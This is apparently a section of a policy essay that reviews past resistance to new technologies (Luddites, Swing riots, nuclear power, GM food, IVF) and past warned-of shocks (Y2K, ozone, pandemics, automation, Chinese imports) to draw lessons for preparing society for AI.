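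The knitters objected to how some employers used knitting frames. Wide frames produced large pieces of material for cheap, cut-and-sewn stockings, which damaged the trade's reputation. Employers also hired "colts", workers who hadn't finished the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In a declaration of 1 January 1812, reproduced in Marxists Internet Archive's *England History. The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, the knitters claimed that a charter from Charles II gave them the right to break certain frames.

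The Luddites chose their targets carefully. Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed wires from the frames and left the wires in churches, withholding them until employers behaved better. That November, attackers forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell and destroyed all the wide frames but left the standard ones alone, even though one of the attackers had just been shot dead.

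Workers had also tried legal methods, but mass petitions, one supposedly with over 130,000 signatures, got little response. In 1809 Parliament repealed the ban on hiring unapprenticed workers in the woollen trades. Once frame-breaking spread, the government sent troops and made it a capital crime. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

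Binfield doubts that machines were the main cause of the Luddite attacks. War had closed export markets, and food was expensive. The attacks ended after the government lifted trade restrictions, food prices fell somewhat, and some employers gave way on wages. Spies and soldiers also helped end them.

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compares two stages of making cotton cloth, spinning and weaving. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 but soon gave up, because cheap yarn created plenty of work for handloom weavers. When power looms arrived, the weavers had no comparable trade to move into. Their real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

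The weavers seem to have understood that machinery could reduce the demand for labour before David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, did. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' protests probably influenced him, though they can't identify when this happened. The rioters of 1779, on the other hand, had been too pessimistic about spinning. Knowing a trade well helps workers predict how a machine will affect it, but doesn't help them predict what other work will become available.

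In *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, the economist Carl Frey (2019) goes further in defending the Luddites, arguing that they "were right to fight back" because they weren't going to share in the gains. Between 1770 and 1840, British output per worker grew by 46 percent while average real wages stagnated. Workers also had few peaceful ways of changing this, since fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832. Frey expects today's workers to express their anger by voting instead. He thinks blocking AI would make everyone poorer in the long run, so he wants governments to soften the disruption before that happens.

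The Swing riots, the largest test of the link between machines and unrest, broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread across much of England. Farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, which separate grain from husks, and sent threatening letters signed "Swing". Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located the machines through farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. There were riots in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 percent of those without one. This difference alone doesn't show that machines caused riots, because farmers might have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry, or bought them in places that differed in some other way.

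Caprettini and Voth compared parishes with different soils to test whether threshing machines contributed to the riots of 1830–1832. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in those years, but they had not had more unrest in earlier decades. This pattern is hard to explain without the machines.

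The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method gives an estimate that each extra machine led to more than six riots, while a simpler comparison gives about 0.4. Part of the gap probably comes from missing records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned the machines in only 36 of those parishes, so there may have been several unrecorded machines for each recorded one.

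The association between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby, where labourers could leave for other work. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to graze a cow. These two comparisons don't use the soil method and are only suggestive, but they are consistent with what happened to the spinners.

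Many of the machines had been running for years before anyone attacked them. Griffin concludes that the attacks usually followed a change in circumstances, such as a slump or a sharp rise in unemployment. If the same holds for AI, a quiet introduction is poor evidence that workers have accepted it, and they could start resisting in the next recession.

The courts had 19 Swing rioters executed and 505 transported to what is now Tasmania. Yet in many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the 1840s. The abstract of an earlier draft, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting also slowed for decades in the riot areas, but the published article does not include this claim. Many rioters had asked for higher wages and more generous poor relief. Some landowners rented plots to labourers, but in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher.

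### Nuclear power

In the mid-1970s, polls usually found that most Americans favoured building more nuclear plants. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped and nobody died, but support for new plants fell and did not recover for many years.

Slovic explained this by what people infer from an accident. A train crash that kills dozens may change very little, because people think they understand trains. But they may take a minor reactor accident as a sign that the engineers don't understand the reactor and that worse could follow. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) presented a broader theory of how social and psychological processes can turn a risk that experts consider minor into a large public concern, with serious economic costs.

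American utilities stopped building nuclear reactors partly because of public fear, but also for financial reasons. They began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. A company that blames protesters for a cancelled reactor may be omitting these financial reasons.

Chernobyl was a far worse accident. When the Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, about 30 people died within months and radioactive material drifted across Europe. Soviet officials said nothing in public until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later, and their silence damaged trust in nuclear authorities everywhere. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and by 1990 Italy had closed its nuclear plants.

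France continued its nuclear programme. It already got most of its electricity from reactors, it had little oil or gas of its own, and a powerful state company ran the programme with limited public debate. The French and the Italians had heard the same news about the explosion, so knowledge of the danger can't explain why they chose differently. It is also much harder to shut down a large industry that already supplies most homes by popular vote than to shut down three or four plants.

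Austria had tried harder than most countries to persuade people in advance. With a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf nearly complete, its government organised public debates in 1976 and 1977 to build support. The debates gave opponents a platform, and in November 1978, four months before the Three Mile Island accident, voters rejected opening the plant in a referendum by 50.5 to 49.5 percent. The result was so close that other factors could have decided it, including voters' wish to embarrass Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost.

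### Genetically modified food

In February 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. The tins had clear labels, cost less than ordinary purée, and sold well at first.

In February 1996, British supermarkets began selling purée made from genetically modified tomatoes. A month later, the government admitted that a fatal brain disease in young people was probably linked to beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. That autumn, American soya arrived in Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers couldn't tell which foods contained modified soya. The modification helped farmers control weeds but gave shoppers no benefit they could see or taste. Supermarkets had stopped selling the purée by the end of 1999, and European governments approved no new modified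 crops between late 1998 and 2004.

American farmers accepted genetically modified crops, but many shoppers hadn't noticed them. Regulators didn't require labels, and in surveys from the 2000s only a minority of Americans thought they had ever eaten modified food, at a time when most processed food contained some. The shoppers' acceptance was therefore fragile, and the difference between Europe and the United States doesn't show that Europeans rejected the science and Americans accepted it.

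In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that genetically modified crops on the market were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Many European opponents had other objections, such as the effects of weedkillers on wildlife or the power of a few seed companies, and a study of food safety doesn't address those.

The European Union's main remedy was to require labels and trace genetically modified ingredients from farm to shop. Most supermarkets responded by avoiding anything that would need a label, so shoppers had little choice in practice. Labels seem to have worked differently in Vermont, which briefly required them in 2016. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that opposition to modified food then fell by about 19 percent there compared with the rest of the United States. Labels may reassure people by letting them refuse modified food, though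 a single small state is weak evidence.

### In vitro fertilization in Britain

On 25 July 1978, in Oldham, England, Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. Critics had warned of damaged babies and of scientists playing God. Britain's Medical Research Council had refused to fund the work in 1971, partly over safety. Louise was healthy, and newspapers around the world printed her photograph.

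IVF had an advantage over nuclear reactors and genetically modified soya because anyone could see who benefited from it. No large group of workers stood to lose from it either. The hardest dispute was over whether scientists should be allowed to experiment on spare embryos.

In 1982 the British government asked a committee of sixteen people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider IVF and embryo research. Two years later the committee recommended allowing both under a licensing authority with legal powers. It also recommended making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The limit falls just before the first trace of the spine appears, but Warnock also defended it on the practical grounds that a limit in days is easy for anyone to understand. Three members opposed all research on embryos.

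The argument continued after the report. In February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, which failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Doctors and the Medical Research Council then set up a voluntary licensing body, while scientists and families with inherited diseases lobbied MPs. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, a London team announced pregnancies from embryos it had screened for such diseases. MPs backed research by 364 to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

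These votes are a better guide to Parliament's views than to the public's, and the 1987 election had changed Parliament's membership. Still, the rules that protected research also addressed some of the worry about it, because an MP who disliked unlimited experiments on embryos could vote to allow them within limits.

Britain passed a law on IVF twelve years after the first IVF birth. The delay was manageable because few clinics offered IVF at first and a voluntary body was already inspecting them. AI reaches hundreds of millions of people within months of a release, and a country that restricts it may fear losing business to one that doesn't. Warnock's committee is therefore a more encouraging model for how to design rules than for how long a government can take to make them.

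### Whether knowledge brings acceptance

Some resistance to new technology comes from people who understand it well. The Nottinghamshire knitters who broke frames knew the machines well. Many opponents of embryo research understood the biology but disagreed with its supporters about the moral status of an embryo, which more knowledge of biology could not have settled.

People who oppose a technology don't always understand it well. In surveys published in 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that the strongest opponents of genetically modified food knew the least science on average but believed they understood the subject best. Workers probably know more about a machine on their own shop floor than shoppers know about a gene in their soya. By this reasoning, translators deserve a closer hearing on AI translation than on superintelligence, and engineers who build AI deserve a closer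 hearing on the systems they build than on what will happen to translators.

Learning more about a technology can also harden opinion against it. In 2003 the British government sponsored *GM Nation?*, a national debate on genetically modified crops with hundreds of local meetings. Because people who attend such meetings often already have strong views, the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved and gave them two weeks to learn about the subject. They grew more worried about the risks, although they also saw more merit in possible medical uses and benefits for poor countries. This was a small group, however, and participants in the Stanford forums on chatbots moved in the opposite direction.

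The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that comparisons with other risks can reduce fears of radiation. They probably can for people who have misjudged the size of a danger, but they are less useful for people who distrust the company running the plant, and may annoy them if the company makes the comparison. British MPs changed their position on embryos after five years of lobbying, but they also had new evidence of a benefit and a licensing scheme to vote for, so lobbying was not the only cause.

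### Rejecting the technology and wanting protection from it

Accepting a technology and accepting preparation for it are separate decisions. A Swing rioter could hate threshing machines and also want better poor relief. Both IVF patients and Britons who were uneasy about the procedure had a reason to want a strict licensing authority. Pollsters often blur this distinction by asking whether people are for or against AI.

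In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth describes what a government could offer people who stand to lose from new machines. Society would adopt the machines and become more productive, and a welfare system would make sure "that people don't lose out too much." The offer has to be credible. English labourers in 1830 had little reason to expect a credible one from a Parliament they couldn't elect, and most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI well.

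People can support restrictions on a technology and still accept it. Frey cites a Pew survey in which 85 percent of Americans supported policies to restrict the rise of robots. The policy Pew described would have limited machines mainly to work that is dangerous or unhealthy for people, so respondents could support it and still welcome robots for jobs such as cleaning chemical tanks.

Sometimes, though, people refuse to prepare for a technology because they want to stop it. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required nuclear plants to have emergency plans for the surrounding area. The owners of the Shoreham plant on Long Island needed local officials to help plan an evacuation. Suffolk County decided in 1983 that no plan could work and refused to take part, and New York's governor backed the county. The plant cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation.

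The county's concern was serious, since Long Island has few roads out. But its refusal was also the opponents' best means of stopping the reactor, because an approved plan would have let it start. Campaigners who want to halt advanced AI could face a similar choice over income support for displaced workers. A good scheme would protect people if the campaign fails, but it might also remove one of the strongest reasons to join the campaign.

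## Past shocks that societies were warned about

Since the 1960s, well-informed people have warned of at least five large shocks: mass unemployment from automation, damage to the ozone layer, computer failures in the year 2000, job losses from Chinese imports, and a pandemic. Governments and companies dealt well with the ozone and computer problems and badly with Chinese imports and the pandemic. The mass unemployment never came. The failures mostly weren't cases in which the public refused to believe the warning, which suggests that public denial isn't the main obstacle to preparation.

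### The year 2000 computer problem

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. Such a program would read 00 as 1900, and might calculate in 2000 that a customer born in 1950 was minus 50 years old. The computer scientist Robert Bemer published the first warning about the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, in 1971 and a blunter one in 1979, as Loeb (2026) recounts in *New Initials, Old Issues*. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, the only response Bemer got was ridicule. The Pentagon promised in about 1974 to adopt dates that included the century, then did nothing.

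Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer operator, told his boss in 1978 that the banking system they ran would go wrong in 2000. De Jager recalled in an oral history by Columbia Engineering that his boss told him to relax because somebody would fix it by then. The reply was complacent but hardly denial, since a manager in 1978 could reasonably expect to replace the software long before 2000. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, had written such programs himself and admitted that he never imagined they would last more than a few years.

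Technicians knew about the Y2K problem long before the people who controlled the budgets did. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) cites a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, in which 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15 percent of senior managers. Only 8 percent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

Auditors probably did more than voters to change this. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof that essential systems would keep working. Visa prepared to fine banks whose card terminals rejected cards expiring in 2000. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the federal effort, and Congress later limited companies' legal liability for sharing information about their repairs.

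Many of the companies and governments that urged precaution on Y2K routinely opposed it on environmental dangers, as Phillimore and Davison (2002) point out in *A precautionary tale*. One likely reason is that ignoring Y2K put a company's own payroll at risk, while most of the damage from its carbon emissions falls on other people.

The public paid attention to Y2K late, when much of the repair work was already under way. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they had heard a great deal about Y2K rose from 39 percent in December 1998 to 64 percent in late August 1999. Over the same months, the share who expected major problems fell from 34 to 11 percent, probably because much of the news was about successful repairs.

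Tests found some alarming faults. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its computers' clocks forward to 1 January 2000, the reactor shut down because the computers couldn't recognise the date. When Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997, the security system let no one in or out. American government and business spent about $100 billion on repairs, according to an estimate in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), and very little went wrong when the date arrived.

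Economists and engineers still disagree about what that proves. Quiggin (2004) argued in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted and that organisations could have left most systems alone until they failed. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern European countries did even less, and none of these countries suffered serious disruption.

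Thomas and the Senate committee offer another explanation for why the late starters did well. By the time these countries began, software companies had developed tools that cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents. Multinational companies had fixed systems in the countries where they operated, and suppliers had corrected their equipment. Where repairs came too late, organisations put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation. If Italy did well partly because Americans had paid for the tools, its success doesn't show that everyone could have waited.

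Italy also spent more than its reputation suggests. The research company IDC estimated that spending in 1999 was about $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Telephone lines are a rough measure of how much digital equipment a country had. These figures probably understate how much more the Americans spent overall, because they cover only the last year before the deadline, when late starters had most of their work to do.

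Part of Quiggin's case rests on evidence from 1999. Consultants had predicted that 35 percent of Y2K failures would occur that year, 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and 55 percent later in 2000. Since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin reasoned, the best forecast for 2000 was also no critical failures, even without further repairs. This is a good argument for stopping repairs early, but by IDC's estimates only about a quarter of American spending took place in 1999, so most of the money had been spent before anyone could have used this evidence.

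Waiting for failures is also safe only if someone notices them. More than 70 percent of companies in American surveys said they had experienced Y2K glitches before the deadline, and they fixed nearly all of these glitches without the public finding out, which supports Quiggin. But in January 2000, a program in nine British hospitals began miscalculating pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of affected babies.

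Y2K repairs to critical systems were probably worth the money, but a sizeable part of the other spending wasn't. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that IDC put the overspending at $70 billion worldwide, about a fifth of its estimate of total spending. The chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC had drawn its conclusion from countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended far less on computers. Quiggin complains that no government carried out a serious evaluation afterwards. Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K business, and Quiggin had publicly called the threat exaggerated before 2000, so both had a reputation to defend.

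Americans have changed their minds about Y2K since it ended. In CBS News' *Poll* of 707 adults on 2 January 2000, 63 percent credited the repairs for the lack of problems, and 32 percent said the problems had never been serious. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over in January 2024, 68 percent called Y2K an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, while 14 percent called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively. The wording differed, but probably not by enough to explain such a large reversal. People remember the expense of successful prevention but have no disaster to compare it with, which may be one more reason voters seldom reward it.

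### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and hairspray, could damage the ozone layer. CFCs drift slowly up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

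A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer was "purely speculative". DuPont had an obvious interest in saying so, but in the mid-1970s nobody had yet observed the damage.

American shoppers acted before their government did. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports a smaller drop in fluorocarbon releases from aerosols, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, or roughly 40 percent before the ban began. Sunstein attributes the public's response to a danger that was easy to picture and a remedy that cost very little, since people worried about skin cancer could buy a different deodorant.

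Federal agencies banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but companies kept using them in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. Public interest then faded, which broadly fits Downs's issue-attention cycle. DuPont reported in 1979 that substitutes were possible but would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of research, according to Grist (2011). After Ronald Reagan became president and further rules seemed less likely, DuPont stopped funding the research.

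The scientific case had also weakened during this lull, so it would be too simple to call it denial. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the National Academy of Sciences first predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16 percent, then lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 percent by 1983. In 1982, some of the American delegates to international talks said they wouldn't have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Their doubt was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it turned out to be badly mistaken.

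In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. Researchers had expected a gradual decline, and they disagreed at first about whether CFCs were responsible. But newspapers could show their readers a "hole", which made the ozone loss an unusually effective focusing event even though it hadn't killed anyone.

DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits on CFCs. Its scientists had just concluded that continued growth in production would deplete the ozone layer under almost any assumptions, and its managers expected strict American rules in any case. Maxwell and Briscoe consider profit the main motive. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few companies had the skill to make them. Customers wouldn't pay the higher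 price while CFCs remained available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. Sunstein is less sure of the motive and suggests that concern for the company's public image also played a part.

The Reagan administration was divided over controls on CFCs until its Council of Economic Advisers compared the costs and benefits. The council found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even using industry's cost estimates. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, so it didn't need to trust other governments before acting.

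European governments had resisted controls on CFCs for a decade. Their publics were fairly indifferent, and CFC exports mattered to Britain's trade balance. But they joined the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which committed its members to cut production of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Governments signed the protocol before an expert panel confirmed, in 1988, that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

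Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that technology and policy each helped the other advance. Early rules gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, and better substitutes made the next rules easier to accept. Later agreements tightened the limits, and by 2018 the Montreal Protocol had ended 99 percent of production of ozone-depleting chemicals (*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The amount of these chemicals in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century. Resources reports that American compliance costs were close to the EPA's estimates.

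### Pandemics before COVID-19

British officials expected a pandemic. Pandemic influenza had been near the top of the government's published register of national risks since 2008. In October 2016, more than 950 people from ministries, local authorities, hospitals and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu that would infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and that social care was a particular weakness.

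Most voters had never heard of Exercise Cygnus. The government did not release the report until October 2020, months after a newspaper had published a leaked copy. Officials began work on its recommendations, but in 2018 and 2019 ministries moved many of the staff to planning for a possible no-deal Brexit. When COVID-19 arrived, officials had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations.

The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national strategy dated from 2011, dealt with influenza, and assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading. Planners therefore concentrated on treating the sick and managing the dead, and gave little thought to mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. Exercise Alice, held in early 2016, had rehearsed an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS and raised questions about quarantine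 and contact tracing, but it had little influence on the plans. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, also criticised the confusingly complex system of responsible bodies, and advisers who seldom challenged one another's assumptions.

In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services ran a similar rehearsal, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, a flu began in China, reached Chicago and killed 586,000 Americans. Federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge, states couldn't work out how to request equipment, and the country couldn't produce enough masks. A draft report described these problems in October 2019. COVID-19 reached the country about three months later, leaving too little time to fix much.

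Some of the problems, however, dated back to the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when the federal stockpile sent out about 85 million respirator masks. Congress and successive administrations never fully replaced them. Masks are cheap and no lobby opposed buying more, but the money went to programmes that people would have missed within the year.

Taiwan and South Korea had learned from their own recent failures. SARS, another coronavirus, killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and the government then set up a permanent command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019, the day Taiwan heard of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, its officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. In South Korea, a MERS outbreak in 2015 infected 186 people and killed 38. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, which infuriated the public. Parliament then gave investigators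 stronger powers to trace contacts, and regulators gained the power to approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first Korean test for COVID-19 on 4 February 2020.

By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed seven people in Taiwan, about 900 in South Korea and more than 70,000 in Britain. Better preparation surely explains part of the difference, but Taiwan is also an island that closed its borders early, and many people in Taiwan and South Korea already wore masks when they were ill. Canada's record is evidence that experience alone is not enough. SARS killed 44 people there, and the government created a national public health agency in response, yet more than 15,000 Canadians died of COVID-19 in 2020.

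The British and American failures resemble Cohen's implicatory denial, because officials accepted the warning but didn't act on it. But the term also suggests that they found the truth unbearable, and there is little sign of that, since officials had written the warnings themselves. They had fixed deadlines for other work, such as Brexit, and voters were unlikely to complain if a minister delayed pandemic planning for another year.

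### Automation in the 1960s

On 22 March 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Two of its three revolutions were in weapons and human rights. The third was "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

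1. Automated systems would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour.
2. Most people received their share of those goods through a job.
3. As jobs disappeared, a growing number of people would therefore have no income in the middle of plenty.
4. So the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income, whether or not they worked.

The public had heard the warning about automation, and politicians took it seriously. American unemployment had reached 7 percent in 1961, and elevator operators and coal miners could see what machines had done to their trades. President Kennedy described keeping people in work despite automation as a major challenge of the decade, and Congress created a commission on automation in August 1964. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the head of IBM and the president of the car workers' union.

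The commission reported in February 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Output per hour had grown faster since the Second World War than before it, but not fast enough to cause mass unemployment if demand for goods kept up. The commission blamed most of the recent unemployment on weak demand, which the government could correct by cutting taxes or spending more. Johnson had signed a large tax cut a month before the memorandum arrived, and spending on the Vietnam War later added to demand. By the time the report came out, unemployment was below 4 percent.

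The sceptics had the better argument, and calling their response denial would be unfair. They looked at the productivity figures, gave a different explanation for unemployment and made a prediction that came true. Rebuilding the economy in 1964 for a world without work would have been a very expensive mistake. The memorandum's forecast might still come true, but anyone who uses it as an early warning about AI has to allow for a lead time of more than sixty years.

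The commission still recommended a minimum income for poor families, 500,000 public service jobs and help for displaced workers who wanted to move, because it thought individuals could lose badly even if the total number of jobs grew. These measures would have been useful whether or not the memorandum was right. Most were never adopted, partly because low unemployment made them seem unnecessary. President Nixon proposed a limited income guarantee in 1969, but the Senate blocked it.

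One industry did prepare. In 1960 dockworkers' leaders on the American west coast agreed to let employers introduce machines freely. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund that protected registered workers from layoffs and helped older ones retire early. Both sides knew roughly which jobs the machines would replace, and the union could have shut the ports if the employers had refused to pay.

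Three decades after he helped write *The Triple Revolution*, the economist Robert Theobald was discussing how neighbourhoods could prepare for disruption from Y2K, according to Columbia Engineering's oral history, which places this in 1996 or 1997. His two warnings show that people can learn little about a particular danger from someone's general willingness to sound the alarm.

### Imports from China

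Congress voted in 2000 to give China permanent normal trade relations, and China joined the World Trade Organization on 11 December 2001. Trade unions and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to them, warned that hundreds of thousands of Americans would lose their jobs. President Clinton replied that China was making nearly all the concessions, since American tariffs on most Chinese goods were already low. Most economists expected the country as a whole to gain, and expected workers who lost their jobs to find new ones fairly soon.

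In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how rising imports from China affected local labour markets in the United States. They divided the mainland into 722 such markets and compared places whose industries competed closely with Chinese goods, such as furniture towns, with places whose industries didn't. A town might also import more because its own factories were failing for other reasons, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise that came from China's growing capacity.

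David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Workers in exposed places mostly didn't move away, and many left the labour force or claimed disability benefits. A later study by Daron Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Brendan Price put the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. In 2021 Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported that employment in the hardest-hit places was still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in Chinese imports had levelled off.

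The national effect is less certain than the local damage. Comparing towns shows that exposed places did worse than others, but it can't directly show how many jobs cheaper materials created elsewhere. Some economists find that the country gained overall, as forecast. The forecasts were mainly wrong about how readily laid-off workers would move to new industries and regions, since a furniture worker in North Carolina rarely became a software tester in Seattle.

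The United States even had a programme for this purpose, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which President Kennedy had won approval for in 1962 to make freer trade acceptable to workers. It paid for retraining and gave extended income support to people who had lost their jobs to imports. But workers had to apply as a group soon after the layoffs and show that trade had contributed importantly to the layoffs. The government approved no petitions from workers in the programme's first seven years.

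Autor, Dorn and Hanson also found that for every $1,000 rise in an area's Chinese imports per worker, government payments to individuals there rose by about $58 per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for 23 cents of that, and disability benefits for about $8. Most displaced workers who got help therefore got it from programmes for the sick, the old or the poor.

The programme reached few workers, but it may have helped those it did reach. An evaluation for the Department of Labor found that participants earned less than similar workers four years later, partly because they had spent time in training. Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones, and estimated that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new petitions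 expire in July 2022.

Denial explains little here, because opponents of the deal saw the danger clearly and supporters relied on past experience, which suggested that workers would adjust. Millions of shoppers gained a little from cheaper goods, while the losses fell on a few hundred towns with little power in Congress. Once the deal had passed, its supporters no longer needed to offer those towns anything.

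### What separates the successes from the failures

The table covers only what people knew or could have known before each shock, so lead time runs from the warning.

| Case | Lead time | Certainty of date | Concentration of costs | Availability of a fix | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K | 29 years from Bemer's first warning | Exact | Each organisation paid to protect itself | Known, laborious | High, but late |
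| Ozone layer | Decades for most of the harm | Gradual, no date | Prevention fell on a few chemical companies | Partial in 1978, promising by 1986 | High in the United States, low in Europe |
| Pandemic | About three years from Cygnus | None | Small public budgets; harm to everyone | Known measures, no vaccine | Low |
| 1960s automation | Supposedly none, as it had begun | Vague | Expected to fall on less skilled workers | Income guarantee, disputed | High |
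| Chinese imports | About two years from the trade deal | Known start, unknown size | Losses fell on particular towns | Assistance programme, too small | High for the deal, low for the assistance |

Public attention is not a very good guide to which responses succeeded and which failed. Companies had begun repairing Y2K faults before most Americans had heard much about them, and European governments signed the Montreal Protocol without much pressure from their voters. Attention was high in the 1960s, when the danger was largely imaginary. More attention probably would have helped with pandemics, though, because ministries were able to move the staff elsewhere when attention was low.

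With both Y2K and ozone depletion, experts could also say what to do, and powerful companies had their own reasons to do it. Neither condition fully held for pandemics or Chinese imports. British officials knew how to buy protective equipment but had planned for the wrong virus, and no large company stood to gain from retraining furniture workers.

Five cases can suggest this explanation but not prove it. They are famous examples, not a random sample. Warnings that people ignored without harm tend to disappear from the record, so a list like this makes warnings look more reliable than they are. The table also has as many columns as cases, so several explanations could fit equally well. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, suggest that a recent failure matters most, but the United States prepared for Y2K without having had an earlier computer disaster on that scale.

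As with Y2K, engineers inside companies hold much of the knowledge about AI, and auditors or insurers could force boards to pay attention before voters do. But Y2K had a fixed date and an agreed repair, while forecasters disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive, and nobody can list every fault that needs fixing. Companies that prepared for Y2K also protected themselves, whereas an employer that replaces its clerks with software doesn't bear most of the clerks' losses.

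A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, much as a handful made most CFCs, so an agreement on AI would need to bind relatively few producers. A company that sold better safety tools might even come to favour strict rules, as DuPont did. But DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another, while no substitute yet offers everything people want from advanced AI without its dangers. Cutting CFCs also benefited the United States even if other countries did not follow, whereas a country that restricts AI on its own may expect its rivals to overtake it.

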